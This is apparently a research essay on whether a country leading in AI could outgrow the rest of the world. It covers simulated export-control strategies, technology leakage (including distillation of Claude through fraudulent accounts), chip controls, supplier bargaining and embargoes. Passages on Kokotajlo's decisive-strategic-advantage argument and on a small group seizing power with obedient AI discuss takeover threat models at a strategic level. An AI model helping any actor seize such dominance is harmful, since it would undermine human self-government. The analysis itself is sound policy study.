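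Sytsma then took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower intervene once the gap was fivefold. One strategy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases.

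| Strategy | Hundredfold gap avoided, without self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, with it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| Denial, medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| Denial, strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Containment, medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| Containment, strong | 19.3% | 0.8% |

Denial works much better without self-reinforcing technology because it weakens several links in the loop through income and hardware. But the first column is based on only about 80 runs, and denial may have only delayed some of the gaps it appears to have prevented. Without intervention, half of these runs took more than 14.5 years to reach a hundredfold gap, so a delay of five or six years would push many of them past the end of the simulation.

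The poor results with self-reinforcing technology depend heavily on how large an effect Sytsma assumed denial would have. Medium denial lowers λ₁ by 0.04, while the positive values of λ₁ average 0.25, so it stops technology from reinforcing itself in only about 8% of the draws where it otherwise would. The test shows that small changes cannot stop a strong feedback, but it gives no evidence on whether the effect of an embargo on chipmaking machines would be small.

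Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology fairly well. In those runs, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps when it began early and 11.5% when it began at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, force mattered a great deal. Tripling the strength of denial at the same fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30% to 93%.

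### Why the frequencies are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology reinforced itself in 62.5% of the draws, or about 2,500 runs. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The overall frequency of hundredfold gaps therefore depends mostly on the share of draws with self-reinforcement. Someone who gave self-reinforcement a 25% chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at 24%. With a 10% chance of self-reinforcement, it would be 13%.

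Sytsma makes clear that the ranges explore possibilities and are not forecasts. Some draw on evidence, such as how quickly smartphones spread and how long chip plants take to build. But β and ρ, which describe how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other, range from 0 to 1 because nobody has measured them for AGI.

The top of the range for λ₁ may be too high. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves by 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale, and assumes that automated research makes the leader's progress four times as fast. If half of that progress matters for the economy and a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others copy it, the result is 0.5 × 0.25 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. This is a constant difference in speed, so it would widen T by 0.5 every year. But using it as λ₁ makes T grow by half its current size every year. The two rates are equal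 when T is 1, but when T is 4 the model widens the gap by 2 a year instead of 0.5. The model also sets no limit on the gap. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, runaway leads would level off at some very large gap.

### Whether AI progress reinforces itself

Suppose two blocs have the same researchers and computers and exchange no ideas. The bloc with better AI pulls further ahead only if better AI raises the percentage rate at which AI improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. The index combines many tests of AI models into one score.

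Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point. The researchers think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect of each point is increasing, so it could pass 15% before long. If the follower copies the leader, λ₁ would be lower still, which makes a negative value more likely for now.

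Measurements of the American lead over China do not settle whether it is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months. At a λ₁ of 0.25, a technology gap would double in less than three years, but variation this large could hide such a trend. Recent news reports also conflict. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap, but in November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

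### What a version with trade would need

The model has one good, one kind of hardware and no trade in goods, so it cannot show whether missing imports would stop the leader. To show that, it would need at least one input that only the follower makes, and a term for how long the leader would take to replace it. If the leader could not expand its hardware without a foreign machine, the existing equations suggest that a lead that depended on the hardware loop would fade until the leader could make the machine itself. In that case μ would fall to zero, and the condition for the loop would become 0 > λ₁λ₃, which is false when λ₁ and λ₃ are both negative.

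With self-reinforcing technology, the lead in the model would keep growing even then, because income depends on T + H, so a large enough T makes up for any shortage of hardware. That is plausible for software, which can improve while running on the chips a country already has, but much less plausible for steel or robots. The new version would therefore also have to limit the ability of better technology to replace a missing part.

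A fuller model would have to track each side's output as well as the ratio between them. An embargo that halved both sides' incomes would leave that ratio, Y, unchanged, so the present model would show no damage. Yet the leader might no longer be able to afford the plants it needed to replace its imports.

Trade can also hold a leader back through prices. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, show that trade can keep income gaps stable even if no technology spreads, because a country that builds up capital faster than others has to sell its growing exports at lower prices. They estimate that when a country grows one percentage point faster, the price of its exports falls by about 0.7% relative to the price of its imports. If that held over a hundredfold gain in relative output, and the leader exported a constant share of its output, its exports would buy only about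 four times as many imports as if it had grown at the others' pace. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and a leader that invented new products or made its own substitutes for imports could avoid part of the effect. But a leader that still needed foreign machines could afford fewer of them than its output suggested.

Finally, λ₁ would have to depend on trade. It now combines the leader's own progress and the follower's copying in one number. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of a leader and a follower, instead separates the follower's own research from what it learns from the leader, and trade could affect both. Sytsma notes that a follower able to buy the leader's AI products might have less reason to develop its own, which would help the leader stay ahead.

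The leader may also need the follower's discoveries. In one scenario in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), no bloc's AI progress can sustain itself alone, but exchange between the leading blocs raises their combined reproduction number to about 1.15. A number above 1 means that each round of advances leads to a larger one. The figure is an assumption used to illustrate the mechanism. If the real world worked this way, a leader that cut off the exchange to stop others from copying it would also end the self-reinforcing progress that made its lead grow.

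## Trade as a route by which technology leaks, and the cost of secrecy

How much a leader would gain by cutting off trade depends on how its rivals learn about its technology. Without trade, they can no longer easily buy its products and take them apart, but they can still spy. RAND's model combines all such copying in one number, and Yudkowsky observes that knowledge crosses borders but doesn't specify how.

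### How technology gets out

The simplest way to acquire technology through trade is to buy a product and take it apart. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell a few dozen jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied one type, the Nene, without a license, and their version powered the MiG-15 fighters that fought American pilots over Korea from 1950. Limiting sales to a few machines gives little protection, because engineers need only one or two to study.

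A large customer can also require the seller to share its technology as a condition of the sale. In 2004 China ordered 60 high-speed trains of a Japanese design from a group led by Kawasaki. Three came complete from Japan, six came as kits, and a Chinese firm built the other 51 with Kawasaki's help. By 2010 that firm had a faster train of its own in service. Kawasaki complained that the new train was largely a Japanese design, while the Chinese side said its engineers had reworked the design.

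Workers know things that can't be learned by examining a machine, and Britain tried for more than a century to keep them at home. From 1719 it punished anyone who recruited its craftsmen for foreign employers. From 1774 it also banned exports of cotton machinery, and from 1781 exports of models and plans. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run the new spinning machines as an apprentice in Derbyshire, sailed for America in 1789, reportedly posing as a farm laborer. A Rhode Island merchant already owned similar machines but couldn't get them to work. Slater rebuilt them from memory, and they started spinning in December 1790, 19 years after Richard Arkwright founded his first water-powered cotton mill in England.

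The bans were only one reason for that long delay. Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843, partly because British machine makers wanted to sell abroad.

Just knowing that a technology works can help others reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and published a graph of how its scores rose with the computing power it used. Forethought argues that this announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and then published its method, so American developers could learn from it in turn.

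Spies can obtain technology that nobody sells or publishes. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project sent home detailed descriptions of the atomic bomb's design. Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the Soviet Union still took four more years to make its first bomb. Much of that time went into producing the plutonium, which spies could not supply. DeepSeek needed far less time to follow OpenAI because it already had the computers.

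### Copying a model from its answers

A newer problem for AI companies is that customers can use a model's answers to train a rival. Developers call this distillation, and often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The best-documented case of copying by competitors is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, and says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

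Anthropic did not sell Claude in China. The developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. A rival that a leader refuses to sell to may therefore still get the product, as long as other buyers can pass it on. If OpenAI is right, the copying also continued after it was exposed. In September the company accused Moonshot of copying on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

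That month three American security agencies named six Chinese companies and argued that distillation was the core of how they build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models, although the Chinese companies released those models for others to use.

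It is harder to tell how much the copying helps. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms and data also mattered. Anthropic's figures cover only the number of answers the developers collected, so they don't show how much the models improved.

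Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the copier still needs chips to train on. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied on it too much could become dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A follower that only distilled could get close to the leader but would have trouble overtaking it.

The seller can defend itself, but the defenses have drawbacks. The three agencies suggest that AI companies should secretly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, but a wrongly suspected honest customer would then pay for worse answers. A company could also stop serving foreigners, but it would lose the revenue they bring in.

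### What economists have measured

In 1995, the economists David Coe and Elhanan Helpman tried to measure how much countries learn through trade. They compared productivity in 22 countries, nearly all of them rich, between 1971 and 1990, and weighted the research of each country's suppliers by how much it imported from them. In their estimates, a 10% increase in that foreign research raised productivity by about 1.1% in a country whose imports equaled 40% of its output, but by only 0.3% where imports equaled 10%. They concluded that trading partners receive about a quarter of the benefits of research in the seven largest rich economies.

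In 1998 Wolfgang Keller repeated the calculation with import shares chosen at random and found benefits at least as large. If invented trade patterns work as well as real ones, the results can't show that the knowledge traveled with the imports. Coe and Alexander Hoffmaister replied that Keller's random shares were so similar that they amounted to a simple average of foreign research, and that the effect disappeared with shares that varied more. Other economists found that a different method made the benefit of foreign research statistically insignificant. Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister found the benefit again in 2009 with data up to 2004.

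Although the role of imports is disputed, Keller's 2004 survey of this research concluded that foreign technology accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries. Keller had earlier found that the benefit of another country's research falls by half with every 1,200 kilometers or so of distance, which suggests that personal contact matters. AI services could weaken the effect of distance, since an engineer can consult a model as easily from another continent as from next door.

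These findings imply that other countries would lose a great deal if they could no longer learn from the leader. But a leader that wants to stay ahead might not be able to prevent that learning just by refusing to sell them goods, because knowledge also spreads through people and publications.

### Why new machines would be built abroad

Forethought finds this spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. The spread follows from Davidson's expectation that most manufacturing would take place abroad, where most factories and workers are. The leader's AI companies would compete to sell their services there, and foreign factories would use those services to build advanced robots. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots in the same places.

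Suppose the leading country has a quarter of the world's factories, and its AI is equally useful in all of them. If every factory doubles its robots each year, the leader still has only a quarter of the world's robots after ten years, however good its AI is. To raise that share, it would have to keep its AI out of most of the factories that could use it.

How the buyers and sellers split the gains depends on competition among the sellers. If only one American AI company sold advice to German manufacturers, it could charge them nearly everything they gained from it. If several companies offered equally good advice, the manufacturers might keep most of the gain. In both cases the robots would be in Germany, where engineers could study them and the government could tax what they produced.

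The American government could forbid such sales, but its own companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson doubts that a country with many rival firms would maintain such a ban consistently, or that its citizens would accept becoming poorer to shut out other democracies. He considers a ban more likely if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and economy, or if a group of allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. He tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it.

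### Keeping the best at home

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, thinks Davidson overestimates how much others would learn. In Kokotajlo's view, the leading company would use its best AI and machines itself and sell the second-best. Buyers would still pay well for these because other suppliers' products would be much worse. The company could spend the money on foreign minerals and labor without giving away its advantage.

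This plan works best for a single seller. If two American companies were evenly matched, each might sell its best model for fear that the other would sell first. The second-best robots would also give foreign factories a start they would otherwise lack.

Kokotajlo also expects fewer secrets to get out once AI systems do the research. Few or no people would then know the important details, so a rival would have almost nobody to recruit or bribe. A company could also stop its AI systems from leaking more easily than it could stop a whole industry of employees. Davidson agrees that spying would decline, but suspects that it accounts for only a small part of how technology spreads. Selling products and publishing results probably matter more.

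Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree mainly about who does the copying. Kokotajlo had people in mind, while Davidson assumed that other countries would have powerful AI too, whether they bought it or built it. Suppose the leader's AI researchers work 100 times as fast as people, and human engineers abroad need a year to copy one of its products. In that year the leader makes the equivalent of a century of ordinary progress, and the copy is worthless. If the engineers have their own AI that works 50 times as fast as people, they finish in about a week, and the leader makes only two years of ordinary progress in that time.

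Davidson accepts that a country using AI six months behind the leader's might copy too slowly if AI software were improving explosively. But he expects that improvement to slow eventually, after which others would reach roughly the same level. The leader's advantage would then depend on how much of the world's industry it had built in the meantime. If factories take a year to double, it would not have built much. Kokotajlo thinks they might double fast enough for the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity by then.

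Kokotajlo also doubts that hosting the factories would protect other countries. European colonizers built railways, mines and plantations all over Africa and Asia, and the people there did not become powerful as a result. Davidson finds the comparison chilling, but points out that an independent government could tax the factories, which colonized peoples could not do.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

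Kokotajlo's 2019 essay gives a simple model of secrecy in which several projects make discoveries and each decides whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use its own secrets and everything published, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more.

Kokotajlo argued that a country 30 years ahead of all others at some point since the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. If progress became 10 times as fast, a lead of three years might be enough, and if it became 100 times as fast, about four months might be. An AI project could perhaps build such a lead by living on investors' money for five years or so instead of selling what it made. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world in this way.

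Some readers objected that investors would soon run short of money. In an economy growing that fast, a fund that could pay for a leading project one year might be too small the next, unless the project earned money by selling something.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a different mistake of his, which was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If all projects hoard all their ideas, they are like identical cars accelerating onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If instead 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the time shrinks greatly.

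In an invented example, the leader starts with 100 secrets. In the first year, the world publishes 90 ideas and the leader finds 10 more that it keeps secret. Both numbers then double every year. The leader's rival learns only what others publish.

| | Ideas published over the next year | Leader's secrets | Time the rival needs to gain that many ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 100 | 13 months |
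| After 2 years | 360 | 130 | 4 months |
| After 5 years | 2,880 | 410 | Less than 2 months |

The leader has four times as many secrets after five years, but its lead in time has shrunk by more than four fifths. To stay about a year ahead, it would have to make as many secret discoveries each year as the whole world published. The correction largely overturns the original model's apparent result that a leader does not need to out-invent everyone else.

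A short lead may still be valuable when progress is fast. The 410 secrets would have taken the world more than four years to discover at the original pace, which is a large advantage but well short of the 30 years Kokotajlo had thought necessary. He now considers his original argument wrong, though he still finds it plausible that one company could dominate if it did, say, 30% of the important research itself. A country with several such companies would presumably have a better chance if they shared their secrets with one another.

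### What secrecy costs

A leader that keeps its technology to itself earns less but gains a larger share of world output than it would have by selling it. Suppose the leader starts with 25% of world output. Without foreign sales, it grows by 30% a year and the rest of the world by 5%. If it sells its technology, it grows by 40% a year and the rest of the world by 30%.

| | Leader keeps its technology | Leader sells it |
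|---|---|---|
| Leader's yearly gain on the rest | 24% | 8% |
| Leader's output after 10 years (from 25) | 345 | 723 |
| Output of the rest after 10 years (from 75) | 122 | 1,034 |
| Leader's share after 10 years | 74% | 41% |
| Time until the leader passes 99% | 27 years | 77 years |

Secrecy reduces the leader's output in the tenth year by more than half, and the rest of the world's by almost nine tenths. But the leader's share of world output passes half in a little over five years with secrecy, compared with almost fifteen if it sells.

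If a leader's technology leaks anyway, keeping it secret may be worse than not trying. Suppose the rest of the world learns enough from spies, publications and former employees to grow by 20% a year instead of 5%. The leader then pulls ahead by only 8% a year, about as much as if it had sold everything, so it has given up the income from sales for almost no advantage. In this example, secrecy improves the leader's position only if it holds the others' growth below about 21%.

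Selling only the second-best products falls in between. If this lets the leader grow by 38% a year and the rest by 20%, the leader's output grows by 15% a year relative to theirs and passes 99% of the world total after 41 years. The leader also gives up very little income, so it might well choose this policy if it cares about both income and rank.

If the leader sold for ten years to get rich and then stopped, the outcome would depend on how fast the rest of the world grew afterward. If that growth fell back to 5%, the leader would pass 99% only about six years later than if it had never sold anything. But buyers would not forget what they had learned, and if they kept growing by 20% a year on their own, the leader would need more than 70 years in all. A leader that plans to become secretive later therefore has to decide early how much to let buyers learn.

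### What chip export controls have achieved so far

The American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in October 2022, is the closest thing to a real test of restricting trade to protect a technological lead. Chips are easier to protect than most products because a buyer can run one for years without learning how to make it. The chip controls mainly deny China computing power, while separate restrictions on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to produce its own chips.

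Some chips get through anyway. The Center for a New American Security, a research organization in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, more than the 100,000 chips in xAI's first Memphis cluster. The range is wide because smuggling is hidden, and the cases that reach investigators may be a small part of the total. In November 2026 American lawmakers were asking whether officials had mishandled one such case, involving the Singapore company Megaspeed and Nvidia's chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

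Chinese developers can also use chips that never enter China by renting time in foreign data centers. On November 16, 2026, the US Department of Commerce moved against this with a rule on chip sales to data centers abroad (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies would need licenses to ship chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Washington thus had to start restricting sales to five other countries to keep chips from Chinese developers.

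Critics can argue that the controls have failed, since Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones. Anthropic, which supports the controls, replies that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to copied answers, and that copying on this scale requires advanced chips. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls, so we can't tell from the gap alone who is right. Kokotajlo's distinction also applies here, because if the gap stays at seven months while AI progress speeds up, the American lead in ability is growing.

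The controls have probably had more effect on chipmaking, where China was still at least five years behind TSMC at the end of 2025. China trailed before the controls began, so they don't explain the whole gap, but losing access to ASML's best machines must have made the gap harder to close. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to build and use their own technology. In 2026 DeepSeek previewed a model adapted for chips from the Chinese company Huawei, as GMA Network reported.

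These restrictions cost American companies money. When the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company had to write off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. Such losses put pressure on the government to relent. It allowed H20 sales again that summer, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, if the government received 25% of the revenue. Less than a year later, the government was tightening the rules again. These reversals support Davidson's doubt that a country with many competing interests could hold its technology back for long.

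An automated leader would have a stronger motive to guard its technology consistently if it believed that secrecy would make it dominant within a few years. Its AI would be easier to protect than its robots, because it could run its best AI in its own data centers and sell only the results, while others could take apart any robot it shipped. It could not keep chipmaking machines from its rivals alone if other countries made them. The United States, for example, needed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its best machines to China.

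## Bargaining, allies and embargoes

The Dutch government could have demanded a lot in return for keeping ASML's best machines out of China. In any such deal, a country's bargaining power depends on which side would lose more, and sooner, if trade between them stopped.

A rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 shows why. Under this rule, each side gets what it could have without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. Suppose a leader and a foreign supplier can earn 100 a year together, while without a deal the leader would earn 60 and the supplier 10. The deal adds 30, so the leader gets 75 and the supplier 25. If the leader then becomes able to earn 85 without a deal, the deal adds only 5, and the supplier's income falls to 12.5, even though the two still trade as before.

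Forethought expects a leader with more than half of world output to have a strong bargaining position. The leader could refuse any deal that would stop it from outgrowing other economies, and they would gain little by holding out, since they would fall behind with or without trade. The leader might therefore benefit from trade and still outgrow them. This reasoning fails if the leader needs an input that it cannot yet replace. Its growth would then stop without a deal, so the supplier could demand a share of its technology.

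### Unequal dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In 1938 Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52% of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for only about 1% of Germany's trade. Either government could have stopped the trade, but only Bulgaria would have suffered badly.

Hirschman argued that a country depends more on a trading partner if it gains a lot from the trade, if adjusting to the loss of that trade would be long and painful, and if the people who live off the trade have political influence. In a 1978 essay he added that such dependence can lead to efforts to end it. The relationship matters far more to the small country than to the large one, so the small country works harder to escape than the large one works to prevent it.

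An AI leader could hurt its trading partners faster than they could hurt it. It could switch off an AI service in minutes, and foreign hospitals and factories that relied on it would suffer the same day. A foreign ban on selling chipmaking machines would take much longer to hurt the leader, because its existing machines and chips would keep working. Its partners could do quicker damage by withholding something its factories use up every day, such as a chemical, but only once its stocks ran out.

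### Control of the hubs

Some countries have power over others because trade and payments pass through a few central points. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that networks tend to grow this way because newcomers join the hub that everyone else already uses. Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories by 2016.

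A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using such a position to gain a bargaining advantage. To do either, the government also needs suitable laws and agencies. For example, the United States used American internet companies to collect foreign intelligence, but had no legal means to make them shut other countries out. In finance it could do both, as long as its European allies agreed.

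If most of the world came to use AI systems that ran in the leader's data centers, those data centers would presumably become a hub too. The leader could see what foreign engineers were working on and refuse to help with anything that threatened its position. Its partners would have their own hubs in chipmaking but much less power over goods like oil. Farrell and Newman note that oil has too many sellers for anyone to control it from a single point.

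Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, find that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it nears control of an input's entire supply. In the simple trade formula used earlier, with an ε of 1, losing a supplier that had half of the market doubles the cost of an input, losing one with 90% raises it tenfold, and losing one with 99% raises it a hundredfold.

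A buyer can therefore gain a lot of security from a small second source. An AI leader's dependence on a foreign monopoly could likewise fall sharply long before the leader made all of the input itself. But Clayton and colleagues also find that when many countries reduce their dependence separately, they break up world trade more than they need to. According to *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation*, the economies of scale and specialization that make trade valuable also make other partners poor substitutes for the dominant one.

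### Why suppliers are strongest early

A supplier that uses its power gives its customer a reason to find a replacement. In 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American parts. According to Farrell and Newman, the decision appears to have led China's government to rethink its reliance on foreign chips and the need to make its own.

A supplier that expects the leader to replace it has to choose between a modest price for a long time and a high price for a short time. Suppose a part is worth 10 a year to the leader for the next ten years and costs the supplier almost nothing to make. The leader can develop its own version but must buy the part until that version is ready.

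| Leader's cost of replacing the part | Time needed | Highest yearly price at which the leader won't bother | Supplier's income over ten years at that price | Supplier's income if it charges 10 a year until replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 years | 1.9 | 19 | 20 |
| 5 | 2 years | 0.6 | 6 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 months | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

Automated engineers would make replacements cheaper to develop. If physical testing still takes two years, the supplier then earns three times as much by charging the full price immediately as by charging less to keep the leader content. Suppliers that expect full automation may therefore make their demands early. If testing also becomes fast, they have little bargaining power whatever they do.

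Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how much bargaining power ASML would have against the first company with superhuman AI. Davidson thinks ASML could turn down a poor offer, wait six months and work with the company's nearest rival. Kokotajlo thinks the AI company could get around ASML by buying it, hacking it, hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers to switch customers. Davidson replies that firms like ASML keep their secrets offline and in people's heads, and that ASML's plants are built from many years of its suppliers' output, so even a much more efficient newcomer would need many months to catch up. But he accepts that ASML's power depends on having someone else to sell to, so it would gain nothing by waiting if the leader could stop rivals from building equally good AI for years, for instance by sabotage.

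### What middle powers could hold on to

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises countries that have no leading AI company to own something that AI makes scarcer. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he named lithography machines and fast memory, which AI needs before it can run, and factories, which turn its ideas into products. An AI that designs a better robot part still needs a plant that can make the part, measure how well it works and send back the results. Leicht thinks such a plant may be almost as hard to build as the AI.

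He urges governments to screen foreign buyers now, because owners may not realize what their factories will be worth. A family firm valued at a few hundred million dollars might accept a few billion from an American investor, and its country would lose a source of income and influence that could have lasted for decades.

Leicht also suggests trading data centers for access to AI. A country would offer a large site within about two years, and in return an AI company would promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. He prefers deals with companies to deals with the American government, which brought food safety standards into its technology negotiations with Britain. A company with billions of dollars of computers in Norway would also have its own reason to lobby Washington against cutting Norway off, so the vested interests Hirschman described would here help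 the weaker side.

Leicht doubts that any of this is enough. If foreign factories are hard to work with, the United States will find it more efficient to rebuild them at home, and the bottleneck will disappear. Even a country that keeps its factories would lose much more by cutting off the United States than the United States would lose by cutting it off. If that gap grew wide enough, Leicht thinks, the country could hardly refuse a demand for land, a military base or a natural resource.

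His advice to modernize factories so that AI companies want to use them should delay the loss of influence. But if a plant full of sensors reports every result to an American AI system, that system would also learn how to build the next plant in Ohio. A country that followed the advice would earn more while its factories were needed, but it might shorten that period.

### Whether an embargo would hold

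The suppliers could do more together than alone. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own leading AI model for about $500 billion over four years. The group would need around 3 million advanced chips, which only the United States could supply in such numbers. To get them, it might threaten to limit sales of lithography machines and memory, or even to sell some to China. The United States could retaliate with tariffs, or by withholding intelligence and help for Ukraine.

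Leicht expects that the project won't happen, partly because its members would have "strong incentives to defect". Britain, Japan and South Korea each still hope to get good terms from Washington separately. To discourage defection, he would have every member pay its whole share on the first day, with no refunds.

Whether one defector can break an embargo depends on whether its members sell the same good or different essential ones. Suppose ten countries sell copper and each has an 80% chance of refusing the leader. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is only 11%, and a large enough seller could break the embargo alone. Now suppose three countries each make a different machine that the leader cannot do without. If each has the same 80% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one does is 99%. In practice the countries would influence one another's decisions, and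 the leader could concentrate its bribes and threats on three governments. Still, an embargo on chipmaking equipment should be far easier to maintain than one on minerals.

Large buyers and sellers outside a coalition can weaken its sanctions, as happened after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. India had bought very little Russian oil before the war, but within two years Russia supplied more than a third of its oil imports. Russia's economy shrank by a little over 1% in 2022 and then grew again. An AI leader under embargo could offer countries that left the coalition much more than cheap oil, such as new medicines or AI services that their neighbors did not have.

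Kokotajlo argues that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in an intelligence explosion, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. He imagines Israel selling drugs, games and software, and spending the money on minerals and materials for robot factories. He adds that even an embargo might fail, depending on how much industry and raw material a robot economy needs to get started.

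Governments can agree on an embargo quickly when the danger is obvious. In August 1990, the United Nations Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait. But a country that sells medicines and buys copper looks like a good trading partner, so any danger it poses may be less obvious. The United States and China could also each veto a Security Council embargo against themselves.

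Israel produces about 0.5% of world output. If its economy doubled every month while others stood still, it would produce about 7% after four months and half of world output before the end of the eighth. Other governments might well act too late. If it doubled every year, they would have more than seven years to notice before it reached half, and rivals probably would not keep supplying it throughout. Kokotajlo's condition is therefore plausible if the advance takes months but unlikely if it takes many years.

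Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking components to make a leading country share its AI. It recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, because countries that fear domination might steal the AI, neglect safety in a race to catch up, or bomb the project.

### Opposition within the leading country

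A leading economy that wanted to cut itself off from trade would also have to overcome opposition from its own exporters and voters. AI companies would lose foreign revenue, and chip designers would lose customers and suppliers. Americans turned against Jefferson's embargo over a much smaller loss than the threefold fall in output that Davidson considers.

Rapid growth would make the lost income easier to accept. If incomes were doubling every year, voters might hardly notice a policy that cut annual growth to 40%, and the government could compensate exporters. But voters might still object on principle to shutting out other democracies, as Davidson expects them to.

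Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power would be more likely to separate. It would not need voters' consent and might want dominance for its own sake. But allies that had supplied an elected government could refuse to supply a dictatorship, and the group would then lose their machines before it could replace them.

A bloc of allies that separated from authoritarian countries would keep those suppliers. It could present the policy as an extension of existing chip export controls, which voters already accept. Forethought notes that a group of governments could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside. An allied bloc is therefore the most plausible candidate for separation, although its members would still depend on each other.

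### Fifty-one people out of a hundred

Davidson raises the puzzle that members of such a bloc could later exclude one another. If 100 people each control an equal part of the economy and larger economies grow faster, 51 of them can outgrow the other 49 by trading only with one another. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and 14 of those 26 can exclude the other 12. If this continues, only two people are left. Anyone who joins the original 51 without knowing who will be excluded later has about a 4% chance of being one of those two, so most people might prefer that the exclusion never start.

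Forethought gives four reasons why the fear of being next might not prevent the first split:

- People take such risks anyway, as they do when they stage coups.
- A shared ideology, such as democracy, may unite the bloc, and no smaller group within it may have an equally strong reason to break away.
- AI may let members make binding promises not to split again.
- If the leader is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from abandoning the other half.

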